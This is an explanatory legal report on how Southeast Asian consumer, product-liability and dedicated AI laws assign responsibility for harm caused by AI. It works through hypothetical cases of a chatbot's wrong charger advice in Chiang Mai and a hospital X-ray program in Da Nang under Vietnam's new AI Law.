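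Trajano defends the governments against the charge that religious conservatism drove their response to Grok. Trajano notes that other conservative societies saw the same images and acted less aggressively, while Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines had experience of blocking platforms over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. That experience is a fair explanation of their speed, but it doesn't address the critics' worry that blocking has become routine.

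The case for acting against Grok was unusually strong, because few people defend a right to publish sexual pictures of real women and children without their consent. Indonesia's method is more open to objection, because for about three weeks it also cut off people who used the Grok app to translate a letter or check code. An order to disable the editing of real people's photos in Indonesia would have restricted much less speech, and X's own use of location limits suggests that this was technically possible.

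Article 40A might have allowed such an order, but a government that can demand almost any adjustment could just as easily order that a chatbot stop criticising the president. Thailand's court procedure offers some protection against that. In early 2021 a judge ordered the removal of a video in which the opposition politician Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit criticised the government's vaccine policy. Thanathorn objected, the court heard both sides, and about a week later it rejected the ministry's request.

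## Consumer and product liability law: who pays when an AI system causes harm

Indonesia's block on Grok and the orders against World restricted what the companies could do, but did not compensate the people already affected. People who want compensation usually have to claim it under consumer law, product liability law or the general law of civil wrongs. Their success often depends on whether the AI was part of a physical product or an online service, because several of these laws date from a time when dangerous products were physical goods.

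### Three routes to compensation

*Misleading conduct* is the simplest basis for a claim. The buyer must prove that a trader told her something false or misleading, that she relied on it and that she lost money as a result. She doesn't have to prove that the product was faulty or that anyone was careless. Singapore's Consumer Protection (Fair Trading) Act 2003, for example, lets consumers sue for up to S$30,000 over conduct that might reasonably have deceived them.

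*Product liability* lets the victim claim from the company that made or imported an unsafe product, even if she bought it from someone else. She normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless. Lawyers call this strict liability. Section 6 of Thailand's *Liability for Damage Arising from Unsafe Goods Act B.E. 2551* (2008) requires less proof. She must show only that the goods harmed her and that she used and stored them normally. The company then has to prove that the goods were safe or that another defence applies.

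*Negligence* is carelessness that harms someone. The victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, did less than a reasonable business would have done, and so caused the loss. The claim applies equally to products and services, so it is the usual fallback. It is also the hardest claim to prove against an AI developer, because the victim must show what a careful developer would have done differently.

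### Whether software counts as a product

Thailand has no law specifically on harm caused by software, according to Legal 500's *Thailand TMT* (2025), which lists the 2008 act among the general laws that may apply. The act defines goods as movable property produced or imported for sale, including farm products and electricity. Champathong's *Liability Arising from Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that the act does not mention software, which Thai lawyers generally treat as intellectual property. The reference to electricity probably weakens the case for including software, because the legislature would not have needed to name electricity if intangible things already counted as goods. Champathong recommends copying Estonia, whose law names both electricity and software.

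The law is easier to apply when software is built into a machine. A self-driving car is movable property whatever software runs it, so its manufacturer is liable for the whole car, including a braking program bought from another company. An injured pedestrian could also claim from the owner under section 437 of the Civil and Commercial Code, which makes people liable for harm caused by vehicles in their possession or control unless they prove force majeure or the victim's own fault.

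Champathong argues that a company selling ready-made software to the carmaker might still escape liability, because the carmaker did not hire it to produce anything. This is doubtful, since the act also makes producers liable and defines producing to include creating and inventing. The software company's better defence is that it never sold any goods.

Under the Thai act, incorrect or unclear instructions can also make ordinary goods "unsafe", so a manufacturer that uses AI to write the manual for a pressure cooker is responsible for the mistakes in it. Because the cooker is itself a product, the victim doesn't have to argue that the AI was one.

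Indonesia's Consumer Protection Law of 1999 defines goods broadly, as tangible or intangible objects that consumers can use. It also requires businesses to compensate consumers for harm from services. A chatbot should therefore fall under the law whether it counts as a good or a service, and the business has to prove that it was not at fault. A paper by Indonesia's House of Representatives (DPR) lists the failure to separate liability for goods from liability for services among the law's faults, though that vagueness is useful to someone harmed by AI.

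The proposed replacement would expressly cover digital goods and let consumers get compensation without proving fault, according to the lawyers Fitrianggraeni and Putri. Companies that buy products for their own use would also count as consumers. Providers of professional services could defend themselves by showing that they met professional standards. This exception could cause disputes, since the maker of an app that gives medical advice might claim the defence even if it employs no doctors.

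The Constitutional Court has found the 1999 law poorly suited to information technology and cross-border trade, but the House is still working on the replacement. Haniyah reported in *DPR Siapkan Aturan Baru untuk Sengketa UMKM Digital* that in July 2026 Evita Nursanty, a deputy chair of one of the House's commissions, was urging colleagues to finish the new law because the old one contained nothing on digital transactions.

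Vietnam's 2023 consumer law, in force since July 2024, makes businesses liable for defective products even if they did not know of the defect and were not at fault. A business can avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence is attractive to developers who admit that nobody fully understands their models. The rules refer to products and goods but not services, and they leave unclear whether an online model counts as a product. Vietnam's AI Law has separate liability rules.

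Whether an AI system is classified as a product or a service matters least in the Philippines. Article 97 of the Consumer Act of 1992 makes manufacturers and importers strictly liable for defective products, and Article 99 does the same for suppliers of defective services. Both cover inadequate information about hazards. For online sales, the Internet Transactions Act of 2023 makes the merchant primarily liable to the buyer and the platform liable in some cases, for example if it failed to take ordinary care.

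Singapore has no strict product liability statute. Its fair trading act covers intangible property, so it applies to misleading claims about a chatbot subscription. The Sale of Goods Act covers only "personal chattels", which English judges have read to include software on a disk but usually not downloaded software. A Singapore court might follow them or decide that the method of delivery should make no difference.

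| Country | Device with AI inside | Online chatbot | Must the victim prove fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Covered by the 2008 act | Probably not "goods" | Not for goods; usually yes for negligence |
| Indonesia | Covered | Covered as goods or a service | No, the business must disprove it |
| Vietnam | Covered | Uncertain | Not for a defective product |
| Philippines | Covered | Covered as a product or a service | No |
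| Singapore | Covered by sale of goods law | Covered by fair trading law; otherwise uncertain | Not against the seller; yes against a manufacturer |

### A charger, a chatbot and 200,000 baht

Suppose a woman in Chiang Mai asks an online shop's chatbot whether a 48-volt charger will work with her electric bicycle's 36-volt battery, and the chatbot tells her it will. She buys the charger for 900 baht and plugs it in, and the battery catches fire. Her losses total 200,000 baht, or about US$6,000: 80,000 baht for hospital treatment, 30,000 baht in wages and 90,000 baht for repairs to her kitchen.

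The shop rents the chatbot from an app maker in Bangkok, which built it on a language model from a developer in California. The charger works properly, and its manual warns against using it with anything but 48-volt batteries. The charger's manufacturer has a good defence, because section 7 of the Thai act protects companies when the user did not follow their clear and correct instructions.

The buyer's best option is a claim against the shop. It chose to answer customers through a chatbot, and the chatbot's answer led her to buy the charger. Under Thailand's Consumer Case Procedure Act, what a business leads a customer to expect can become part of the contract. She can then claim that the shop promised a compatible charger and delivered an incompatible one. She needs a screenshot of the conversation, but she doesn't have to explain how the model works.

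A claim against the shop under the 2008 act is harder because a seller is liable only if it cannot identify the producer or importer. But if the shop imported the charger itself or sold it under its own brand, she could argue that the chatbot's false information made the charger unsafe. The shop would reply that the manual was correct. If the shop had ignored earlier complaints about its chatbot, the court could add punitive damages of up to twice her actual loss, for a total of up to 600,000 baht.

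Her case against the app maker is weaker. She has no contract with it, and a product claim requires a court to accept that an online chatbot is movable property. To prove negligence, she would have to show that a careful app maker would have tested the chatbot on questions about voltage or stopped it from answering them.

She also has to find out what went wrong, though she saw only the answer. The shop may have listed the wrong voltage in its catalogue, the app maker's software may have retrieved the page for another charger, or the developer's model may have produced a wrong answer from the right page. The 2008 act spares victims from proving which company in the chain caused the harm only when all the companies are liable for the same goods.

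The foreign developer is the furthest removed from the harm. It can argue that it supplied a general model, that the app maker decided how to use it, and that its terms warned against relying on it for safety. Even if the model misread the page, she would have to show that the mistake was a defect. A model that answers a million questions about chargers and gets 50 wrong may be more reliable than the shop's staff. The Philippine test is whether a product offers the safety people can rightfully expect. In applying it, a court could reasonably compare the model with a human assistant, a rival model or one that refuses to answer.

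She may also be unable to prove causation, because the battery may already have been faulty and the fire may have destroyed the evidence. All three companies can argue that she would have avoided the fire by reading the manual.

In Singapore, the same buyer would have a straightforward claim under the Sale of Goods Act. When a buyer tells a seller what she needs goods for, the goods must be reasonably fit for that purpose, unless it was unreasonable for her to rely on the seller's judgment. Telling the shop's chatbot about her battery should count as telling the shop. In the Philippines, she could argue that the shop's advice was a defective service.

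### Why AI makes claims harder

An engineer can usually take a failed heater apart, but a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so a correct answer in court proves little about the answer the consumer received. The useful evidence is the record of the conversation, the model version and the documents the model retrieved, all of which the companies hold. Thailand's Consumer Case Procedure Act helps consumers by making businesses prove facts about design, production or services that only the businesses know, though it helps less when a developer has deleted its logs.

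Software updates cause a separate problem, because sales law mainly concerns the condition of goods on delivery. Thailand's House approved a draft "lemon law" in principle on 24 June 2026. *Draft Product Defect Liability Act* (Matra and Wudhiprecha, 2026) explains that the bill would presume that a defect appearing within six months existed on delivery, so the seller would have to prove otherwise. This would help the buyer of a robot vacuum that never worked properly. If an update in the eighth month made the vacuum fall down the stairs, the presumption would no longer apply, and the seller could truthfully say that the machine was sound when delivered. Indonesia's 1999 law fits updates even less well, since it requires businesses to pay compensation within seven days of the transaction.

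The Thai draft might also not cover the chatbot's advice about the charger. It would treat goods as defective if they are unsuitable for a purpose the seller described in publicly available information, and a private chat may not count as public. The drafters could fix this by covering anything the seller told the buyer. In July, Matra and Wudhiprecha expected the remaining steps to take about six months. The act would then take effect 180 days after publication and would not apply to earlier sales.

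Businesses cannot always use contract terms to avoid liability to consumers. Section 9 of Thailand's 2008 act prevents businesses from relying on disclaimers for unsafe goods, and the draft lemon law would void "as-is" clauses that disadvantage buyers. Philippine and Indonesian law also void many such terms, and businesses in Singapore cannot use a contract to exclude liability for injuries caused by their negligence. A notice under the chat window that "AI can make mistakes" is harder to strike out because it does not exclude liability, but the shop can use it to argue that the buyer should not have relied on the answer.

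Contracts between businesses decide who bears the final cost, and the company best able to correct the model may pay nothing. Suppose the shop pays the Chiang Mai buyer her 200,000 baht and then seeks to recover the money from the app maker, whose contract limits its liability to a year's fees. If the fees are 2,000 baht a month, the shop recovers 24,000 baht and bears the other 176,000. Thai courts can limit the effect of unfair standard terms, so the shop might recover more, but only after another lawsuit.

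Suing the developer directly would rarely be worth the money. A Thai judgment does not by itself let anyone seize assets in California, so the buyer would need a second case there, which could easily cost more than US$6,000. The Philippine Internet Transactions Act applies to foreign businesses that deliberately serve the Philippine market, even if they have no office there, but like Indonesia's rule on foreign companies' standard terms, it does not ensure that they pay.

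Pooling claims can make them affordable. Thailand's 2008 act lets the Consumer Protection Board and accredited associations sue on behalf of victims, mostly without paying court fees. ASEAN Consumer's *Consumer Protection Law*, a commentary on Indonesia's 1999 law, treats class actions and the shifted burden of proof as that law's breakthroughs. Class actions and suits on behalf of victims work best when the same fault harmed everyone. A thousand people who each received a different bad answer from a chatbot would be difficult to represent together.

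Indonesia also has local dispute bodies meant to resolve consumer claims cheaply. According to Fitrianggraeni and Putri, the draft law would fund them from the national budget, let them enforce final decisions, and create a national online system for complaints and mediation. These changes could matter more to someone with a 200,000-baht injury than how the law defines a product.

### Cases so far

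No court in the five countries is known to have ordered a company to compensate a consumer for an injury caused by an AI system. Gunadi finds no Indonesian decision on the question, and Drew & Napier expect courts there to apply ordinary tort and contract law. They read two Indonesian rulings on deepfakes, one involving a romance scam, as confirming that unlawful use can create civil as well as criminal liability. Those cases concerned unlawful content, so they offer little guidance on whether a company is liable when its product fails during normal use. The Philippine Supreme Court had not decided any case on AI as of July 2024, when Drew & Napier last updated their Philippines chapter.

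The region's closest precedent is a cryptocurrency case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades that two companies' software had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer had known and held the exchange to the trades. That approach suits software that follows fixed rules, but the trial judge had left open whether more independent AI would need different treatment. The approach may be hard to apply to the Chiang Mai case, because nobody at the shop or the developer had any belief about her charger.

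A Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is much more like hers. An airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could apply after his trip for a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages. The decision is not binding in Southeast Asia, but its reasoning is easy to apply there, since the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer customers.

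The law is less clear on claims against developers. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue a product liability claim against Character.AI over her son's suicide, treating the design of the chatbot app as a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the app was defective. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It also lets courts presume a defect or causation when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

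Southeast Asian product liability law has produced little litigation, even over products without AI. Bangkok Post's *Unsafe Products* (2022) noted few landmark Supreme Court decisions on Thailand's product liability act, which had then been in force for nearly 14 years. Thai awards for defective goods have traditionally been low, according to Price Sanond's *Thailand’s Product Liability Law and Consumer Case Procedures Act*. Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2023* (2023) found no example of a company prosecuted or fined for breaching the product safety duties that Thailand introduced in 2019. Some victims may have settled privately, but the public record gives companies little reason to fear lawsuits or penalties.

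### Whether the threat of paying makes AI safer

Supporters of liability argue that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. Suppose the shop's chatbot causes one 200,000-baht injury a year, and the shop could prevent it by paying an employee 120,000 baht a year to answer all questions about voltage. If every victim claims, the precaution saves the shop 80,000 baht a year. No regulator has to know anything about chargers, and the shop can choose a cheaper precaution if it finds one.

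The argument fails if most victims never claim. If only one in four does, the shop expects to pay 50,000 baht a year, which is less than the cost of the employee, so it has no financial reason to hire one. Punitive damages can restore the incentive. At the Thai maximum, each successful claim costs 600,000 baht, which raises the shop's expected cost to 150,000 baht a year and makes the employee worth paying for. But courts can award punitive damages under the 2008 act only if the company knew of the danger or was grossly negligent. For most small injuries, making claims cheaper to bring and requiring companies to keep chatbot records would probably do more.

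Liability works badly for very large harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984. A developer with US$1 billion in assets loses the same amount whether its model causes US$1 billion of damage or US$100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first US$1 billion. Compulsory insurance would raise the sum available, but it would be hard to price because insurers rely on past claims and there are hardly any for AI. Safety rules that apply in advance, such as those bank supervisors impose, do not depend on the company being able to pay afterwards.

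Advance rules also have a weakness, because a regulator must guess what will go wrong with a model that the developer usually knows better. But these rules can support liability claims. If a developer skips a required safety test, a victim can use that failure as evidence of negligence.

Compensation cannot undo irreversible harm, even when the defendant can afford to pay it. If patients die because an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's network, their families would also struggle to win a claim against the developer, which would blame the attacker and argue that he could have used another model.

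## What a dedicated AI law adds: Vietnam's statute and the drafts elsewhere

Consumer law and criminal law mostly help people after an AI system has harmed them. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence also sets out what companies must do before they put a system into use. The National Assembly passed it on 10 December 2025 with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ten of the law's 35 articles set industrial policy, on matters such as computing infrastructure, a development fund and training for engineers. Most of the others cover what AI companies and their customers must do, and who checks them.

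### What the law covers

The law applies to Vietnamese and foreign organisations and individuals that take part in AI activities in Vietnam, from research to everyday use. It excludes activities that serve only defence, security or cryptography, according to the government's English translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike a data-protection law, it also covers systems that process no personal data, such as software that runs a port's cranes.

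Article 7 bans some conduct regardless of the system's risk. For example, nobody may use AI to exploit the vulnerabilities of children or elderly people in ways that harm them. Several of the bans add little to older law, such as the one against using AI to commit illegal acts. Two others are more original, forbidding anyone to disable the human oversight that the law requires or to erase mandatory labels and warnings.

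The law also sorts AI systems into three classes:

- *High-risk* systems can cause significant harm to life, health, people's rights and interests, or national security.
- *Medium-risk* systems can confuse or manipulate people who do not realise that they are dealing with AI or with something AI made.
- *Low-risk* systems are all the rest.

The medium-risk class is based on deception rather than on a moderate level of harm. A chatbot that poses as a human ticket seller is medium-risk even if it could do nothing worse than book the wrong film. A program that orders a shop's stock is normally low-risk, though its mistakes could cost far more.

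Providers classify their own systems before putting them into use. A deployer inherits the provider's classification, but if the deployer's changes to the system raise the risk, the two have to reclassify it together. The Ministry of Science and Technology leads supervision. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically and check medium-risk ones through reports and random samples. They look at low-risk systems mainly after an incident or complaint. If they find that a provider has classified a system dishonestly, they can order it to reclassify the system or suspend its use.

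During an inspection, companies must hand over technical files, system logs and training data. The law's accountability duties do not extend to source code or a model's parameters. An inspector investigating why a program failed can therefore examine its training data and logs, but may have to rely on the company to run tests on the model.

### Duties on providers and deployers

Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. They must manage risks, check the quality of their training and test data, keep technical files and logs, and design each system so that people can supervise it and intervene. Before a system goes into use, they need a *conformity assessment*, which verifies that it meets these requirements. Deployers must use the system for its intended purpose, monitor it and ensure that a person can step in.

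The provider must also tell the deployer the conditions for safe operation, the risks it has found and how to manage them, according to Nam Dương, in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*. A Vietnamese bank that buys a high-risk system can therefore insist on this kind of information, which Singapore's data-protection guidelines only encourage suppliers to share.

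Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system also requires certification by an outside body, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. Officials then have someone to contact, but the provider may not have assets in Vietnam from which they can collect a fine.

The transparency rules cover far more than high-risk systems. If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that users know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in the audio, images and video their systems generate. Deployers must visibly label realistic fakes of real people or events. They must also tell the public when AI-made content, including text, could mislead people about what is authentic.

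These labelling duties fit companies better than private wrongdoers. The law's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-commercial purposes, so it probably doesn't cover a man who posts a fake nude of a colleague out of spite. Prosecutors would have an easier case under Article 7 or the Cybersecurity Law's ban on faking someone's image.

### What the decree and the high-risk list settled

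The law left many details for the government to set. Under Decree 142/2026, which took effect on 1 May 2026, providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems must prepare a dossier on the system's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards, then notify the ministry through an online portal. The portal issues an identification code automatically, according to Tilleke's *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), so notification registers a system rather than licensing it. Index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains that the decree classifies AI systems but not models that aren't part of a system.

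The decree also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of public services. Companies have 72 hours to report an emergency or a loss of control and five working days to report other serious incidents, followed by a fuller report within 15 days. The deadlines run from when the company confirms the incident, which it must do as soon as it has enough initial information. Reporting does not count as admitting fault, according to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*. This protection is useful because companies have a reason not to report if they expect their reports to be used as evidence against them.

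The most important part missing when the law took effect was the list of high-risk systems. The prime minister's office issued it four months later, on 30 June, as Decision 33/2026, and it has applied since 15 August. The high-risk duties apply only to systems on the list, according to Tilleke's *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The list has 46 entries in six sectors, and 31 of them concern transport, mostly aviation.

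Many entries on the list apply only when no human reviews what the system does. The list covers a bank's credit-scoring program if it makes the final decision, no credit officer independently approves the loan, and the amount reaches a threshold set by the State Bank, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). As with Indonesia's right to object to "solely" automated decisions, a bank could try to escape the rule by having an officer approve whatever the program recommends. Inspectors could argue that such approval isn't "independent", but they would have to find out how often the officer disagrees with the program.

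Some entries allow surprising uses. For example, a government office may use AI to classify people by ethnicity or religion and base administrative measures on the result, as long as an outside body has certified the system. Certification can show that the system works as designed and that someone supervises it, but it is a poor way to decide whether officials should classify people by religion at all.

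### An X-ray program in a Da Nang hospital

An imaginary hospital in Da Nang buys a program that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays. An American developer trained the underlying model, and a company in Singapore sells the program under its own brand. A radiologist looks at every image before making a diagnosis. The Singapore company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the patients are affected persons.

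An X-ray program that only marks images seems to fit the law's general description of high risk, because a missed tumour can kill a patient, but neither of the list's two healthcare entries covers it. Both entries are about robots. One covers robots that take part in surgery or guide it, and the other covers robots that treat a patient's body without a professional confirming each adjustment.

Tilleke reads the decree to mean that only listed systems count as high-risk. Viet An Law sets out the decree's general criteria next to the list, which could suggest that an unlisted system may also be high-risk. Tilleke's reading is more persuasive because the list defines its entries so narrowly. Specifying which surgical robots count would make little sense if officials could add any other medical program under the general criteria.

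The X-ray program is probably not medium-risk either, so if used as planned it would fall in the lowest class. The radiologists know they are using AI, and the decree exempts systems that do not deal directly with the public. If the hospital offered patients an app that discussed their scans in the voice of a doctor, the app could be medium-risk.

A bank's credit program moves onto the high-risk list if the bank removes the officer who approves large loans. But because the list focuses on robots, no entry would cover the hospital's program even if the hospital removed the radiologist and let the program diagnose patients alone. Other rules would apply, including those on who may practise medicine, but the AI Law's strictest duties would not.

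Even in the lowest class, the AI Law adds several duties that data-protection, consumer and cybersecurity law did not impose:

1. The Singapore company must classify the program before anyone uses it, and is legally responsible for getting the class right.
2. The hospital must work with the company to reclassify the program if it makes changes that raise the risk.
3. Both must explain the program to officials if there are signs that it has broken the law or harmed someone's rights.
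4. Both must respond to serious AI incidents, report them and preserve the relevant logs.
5. They must suspend or recall the program if the authorities require it.

The duty to report incidents may matter most. If an update made the program miss small tumours and the hospital discovered this only after a patient had died, older law might have treated the death as a matter between the hospital and the family. Under the decree, the ministry should hear of the fault within days and can warn other hospitals that use the same version.

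The ministry is less certain to hear of a near miss. The law's definition of a serious incident includes events that only risk significant harm, but the decree, according to Viet An Law's summary, defines incidents by the harm they cause. If the radiologist catches the error in time, the hospital may decide it has nothing to report, although other hospitals could learn just as much from it.

A public hospital may have one more duty. Article 27 requires agencies to publish an impact assessment when their public services use AI that is high-risk or that significantly affects human rights or the public interest. AI can fall into the second category without being on the list. Whether a public hospital counts as an "agency" is debatable, but if it does, the X-ray program could need a published assessment even as a low-risk system.

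The law also provides for stricter risk management in healthcare, including proof that systems are reliable in real conditions, but leaves the details to the government and the ministries. For the hospital in Da Nang, a detailed health ministry rule on testing diagnostic programs could matter more than everything else in the statute.

A surgical robot shows how much depends on the class. The table compares the duties that the AI Law adds in each case.

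| Duty under the AI Law | X-ray program | Surgical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the system before use | Yes | Yes, with a dossier and notice to the ministry |
| Report serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Maintain a risk-management system and logs | No general duty | Yes |
| Pass a conformity assessment before use | No | Yes |
| Keep a contact point in Vietnam if the provider is foreign | No | Yes |
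| Compensate victims even if everyone followed the rules | No | Yes, and the hospital pays first |

Some of the robot's extra duties resemble those in Vietnam's medical-device rules, which already apply to diagnostic software as well as machines. For the first type of robot on the list, which includes fully autonomous surgical robots, the provider may carry out the conformity assessment itself. Only robots of the second type, which adjust a treatment without confirmation, need a certificate from an outside body.

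### Who pays in Da Nang

The compensation rule is the clearest improvement on the laws available to the buyer of the battery charger in Chiang Mai. If a high-risk system injures someone even though everyone ran it according to the rules, Article 29 makes the deployer, such as a hospital, pay compensation. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the model, the software or the hospital's settings caused the injury. The hospital can then ask the provider or developer to reimburse it. The rule has exceptions for emergencies, events beyond anyone's control and victims who intentionally caused all of the harm.

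Tilleke describes this as strict liability even when the provider is fully compliant, but the law's text requires the deployer to pay first. Reimbursement also depends on any agreement between the companies, so a provincial hospital could bear most of the cost, like the shop in Chiang Mai. The law encourages companies to have liability insurance but doesn't require it.

None of this applies to the patient whose tumour the X-ray program missed, because the program is not high-risk. Her family would have to prove that the hospital was careless, or persuade a court that the program counts as a product under the 2023 consumer law. Vietnam's new liability rules therefore cover only a few dozen kinds of system, and existing law still governs claims about the rest.

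### Where the AI Law depends on older law

Article 7 bans using data to build or run AI in ways that violate the laws on data, personal data, intellectual property and cybersecurity. It sets no new standard for the data. If the American developer trained its model on patients' scans without their consent, whether that was illegal would depend on the personal-data law. If it was, the developer would also have violated the AI Law.

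If a hacker tampers with the hospital's program, the AI Law makes the hacker liable, and the hospital or provider shares the liability if it was at fault for letting the hacker in. To decide what counts as fault, a court would probably look to cybersecurity rules and the Civil Code. The hospital might have to report the break-in separately under the AI, cybersecurity and personal-data rules, because the decree keeps the other reporting duties in place. However, where a provider needs a classification dossier, the decree lets it use an impact assessment prepared under the personal-data law as all or part of that dossier.

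The AI Law depends most heavily on other instruments for penalties. It allows administrative sanctions and criminal prosecution but specifies no penalty amounts and leaves the administrative details to the government. In August the government issued a decree on penalties for breaches of cybersecurity and personal-data rules, according to LuatVietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026). Another decree, effective 22 December 2026, caps fines in the digital technology industry at 100 million dong for individuals and 200 million for organisations, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Vi phạm trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số* (2026).

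It is not clear that the December decree covers breaches of the AI Law. Article 33 of that law repeals the AI chapter of Vietnam's 2025 act on the digital technology industry, so Baker McKenzie is right that the new law replaces the chapter. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam's new Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the chapter's provisions as still in force. Because of the repeal, a breach of one act is not automatically a breach of the other. If the fines do apply, 200 million dong is less than US$8,000 and a fifteenth of the usual maximum under the personal-data law. A suspension would be a greater threat to a large provider that ignored its classification duties.

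The National Assembly has also kept adding AI rules to other laws. A new Law on Data Security bans the misuse of data, algorithms and AI to manipulate information in ways that undermine national security or public order, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam bans AI-driven information manipulation that threatens public safety* (2026). The ban overlaps with Article 7 of the AI Law, so several authorities can still claim the same case.

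### The request for an 18-month delay

Providers and deployers of systems already in operation when the AI Law took effect on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. If the Da Nang hospital was already using its X-ray program when the law took effect, it has until the September deadline. In the meantime, officials can still suspend any system they believe could cause serious harm.

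Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam to delay implementation, particularly certification and enforcement. It said an 18-month moratorium would give companies stability. CCIA (2026) argued that the implementing rules were unfinished and that the country still had to build up its capacity to assess systems, and warned that haste could deter companies from entering the market.

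The government went ahead with the law on 1 March. In May, five American business groups wrote to the prime minister, pointing out that the law's transition periods cover only existing systems. They requested a transition period of 18 to 24 months for new systems, with no penalties for a company's first violation during that time (BSA, *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree*, 2026).

Events in the following weeks supported part of the industry's case. According to Viet An Law, companies with existing systems had to file a notice and a compliance plan through the ministry's portal by the end of June. On 5 June, Tilleke reported that the portal had not opened and that the ministry had announced no other way to file. VCI Legal's *Vietnam's New AI Decree 142* (2026) added that it was unclear which organisations were licensed to carry out conformity assessments.

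Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* reported that some local firms also feared the high-risk criteria would delay their products and overload small start-ups with paperwork. The law offers them help, including support with the cost of conformity assessments, free model documents and vouchers for computing power. The money comes partly from a new fund, so how much a start-up receives depends on how quickly the state sets up the fund.

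The case against a general delay is that most of the law's duties do not need a portal or a certifier. A company can already label a deepfake or keep its logs. Very few products need certification by an outside body. One healthcare entry on the list requires it, and no education or banking entry does. The government could have postponed only the filings and certificates.

Kashyap (2026), in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms*, accepts that companies may need time but wants governments to attach conditions to any delay. Suppliers should hand over their test results and known limitations, and hospitals and banks should test the systems on their own patients and customers, since a model that does well on English-language data may still misread medical notes in Thai. Kashyap also notes that a delay would postpone only the AI-specific duties, because hospitals would still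 be bound by health, consumer and data-protection law. A delay is therefore less dangerous than it sounds, though it would leave a gap where the older laws do not require incident reports.

The government eventually made some concessions. The final decree relaxed the deadlines for reporting incidents, according to MLex's *Vietnam finalizes AI implementation decree, relaxes incident-reporting timelines* (2026). Under Decision 33, providers and deployers of listed systems that start operating between mid-August 2026 and mid-February 2027 have until 1 March 2027 to comply. This gives hospitals a strange incentive to start using systems before the mid-August cutoff. The compliance deadline for a surgical robot that started operating on 14 August 2026 is in September 2027, but the deadline for one that started two days later is six months earlier.

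The business groups also wanted the list to leave out systems that only support human decisions, and the final text comes close to doing so. They had less success opposing numerical thresholds. For example, the entry on AI that allocates landing slots still applies only at international airports with more than five million passengers a year. Such a threshold is crude, but airport operators can tell immediately whether the rule applies to them.

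### The drafts in Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines

None of the other drafts yet imposes any duties on hospitals. They also differ in legal rank, which would affect what each could do even after adoption.

| Draft | Latest known stage | Binding force | Gap it is meant to fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia: presidential regulations on AI ethics and the national roadmap | Still in preparation in October 2026 | Below an act; would mainly direct ministries | Separate and inconsistent rules in each sector |
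| Indonesia: AI act | Proposed in November 2026 for the 2027 legislative programme | Full force of an act, if passed | Penalties and rights that a regulation cannot create |
| Thailand: AI bill | Public hearing closed in August 2026 | Full force of an act, if passed; royal decrees would name the high-risk systems | No general duties for high-risk AI |
| Philippines: several bills | Pending in Congress | None until Congress passes one and it becomes law | No lead authority for AI; weak protection against deepfakes |

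Indonesia's two presidential regulations were awaiting the president's signature in September, according to Kashyap. Once in force, they could require the health ministry to write AI rules for hospitals that match those of other ministries. A hospital in Surabaya using the same X-ray program might then have to test it and report its failures, but only if existing health law let the ministry demand this.

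Vietnam's experience supports the Jakarta Post's argument that executive instruments alone are not enough. An Indonesian presidential regulation would be a weak basis for requiring a hospital that was not at fault to compensate a patient, and a later president could replace it without asking the House of Representatives. These are reasons to pass an act as well, but not to delay the regulations. Even in Vietnam, hospitals had to wait for a decree and a decision after the law took effect to learn which of their systems were high-risk.

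The November proposal would put an AI bill on Indonesia's legislative programme for 2027, the list of bills that the House and the government plan to work on that year. Being listed does not guarantee that the bill will pass, because the House often carries bills over to the next year. The data-protection act took more than two and a half years to pass after the president sent it to the House, and work on its agency continued after that.

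Thailand's bill is closer to Vietnam's law in form. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency's 2025 principles proposed that foreign providers of high-risk systems appoint a representative in Thailand and that deployers keep those systems under human supervision. The July 2026 draft leaves the list of high-risk systems to royal decrees, with good reason, since the cabinet can update it as products change. But if the cabinet named only robots, as Vietnam's list does, even strict duties in the act would change very little for a hospital in Chiang Mai that uses AI to read scans.

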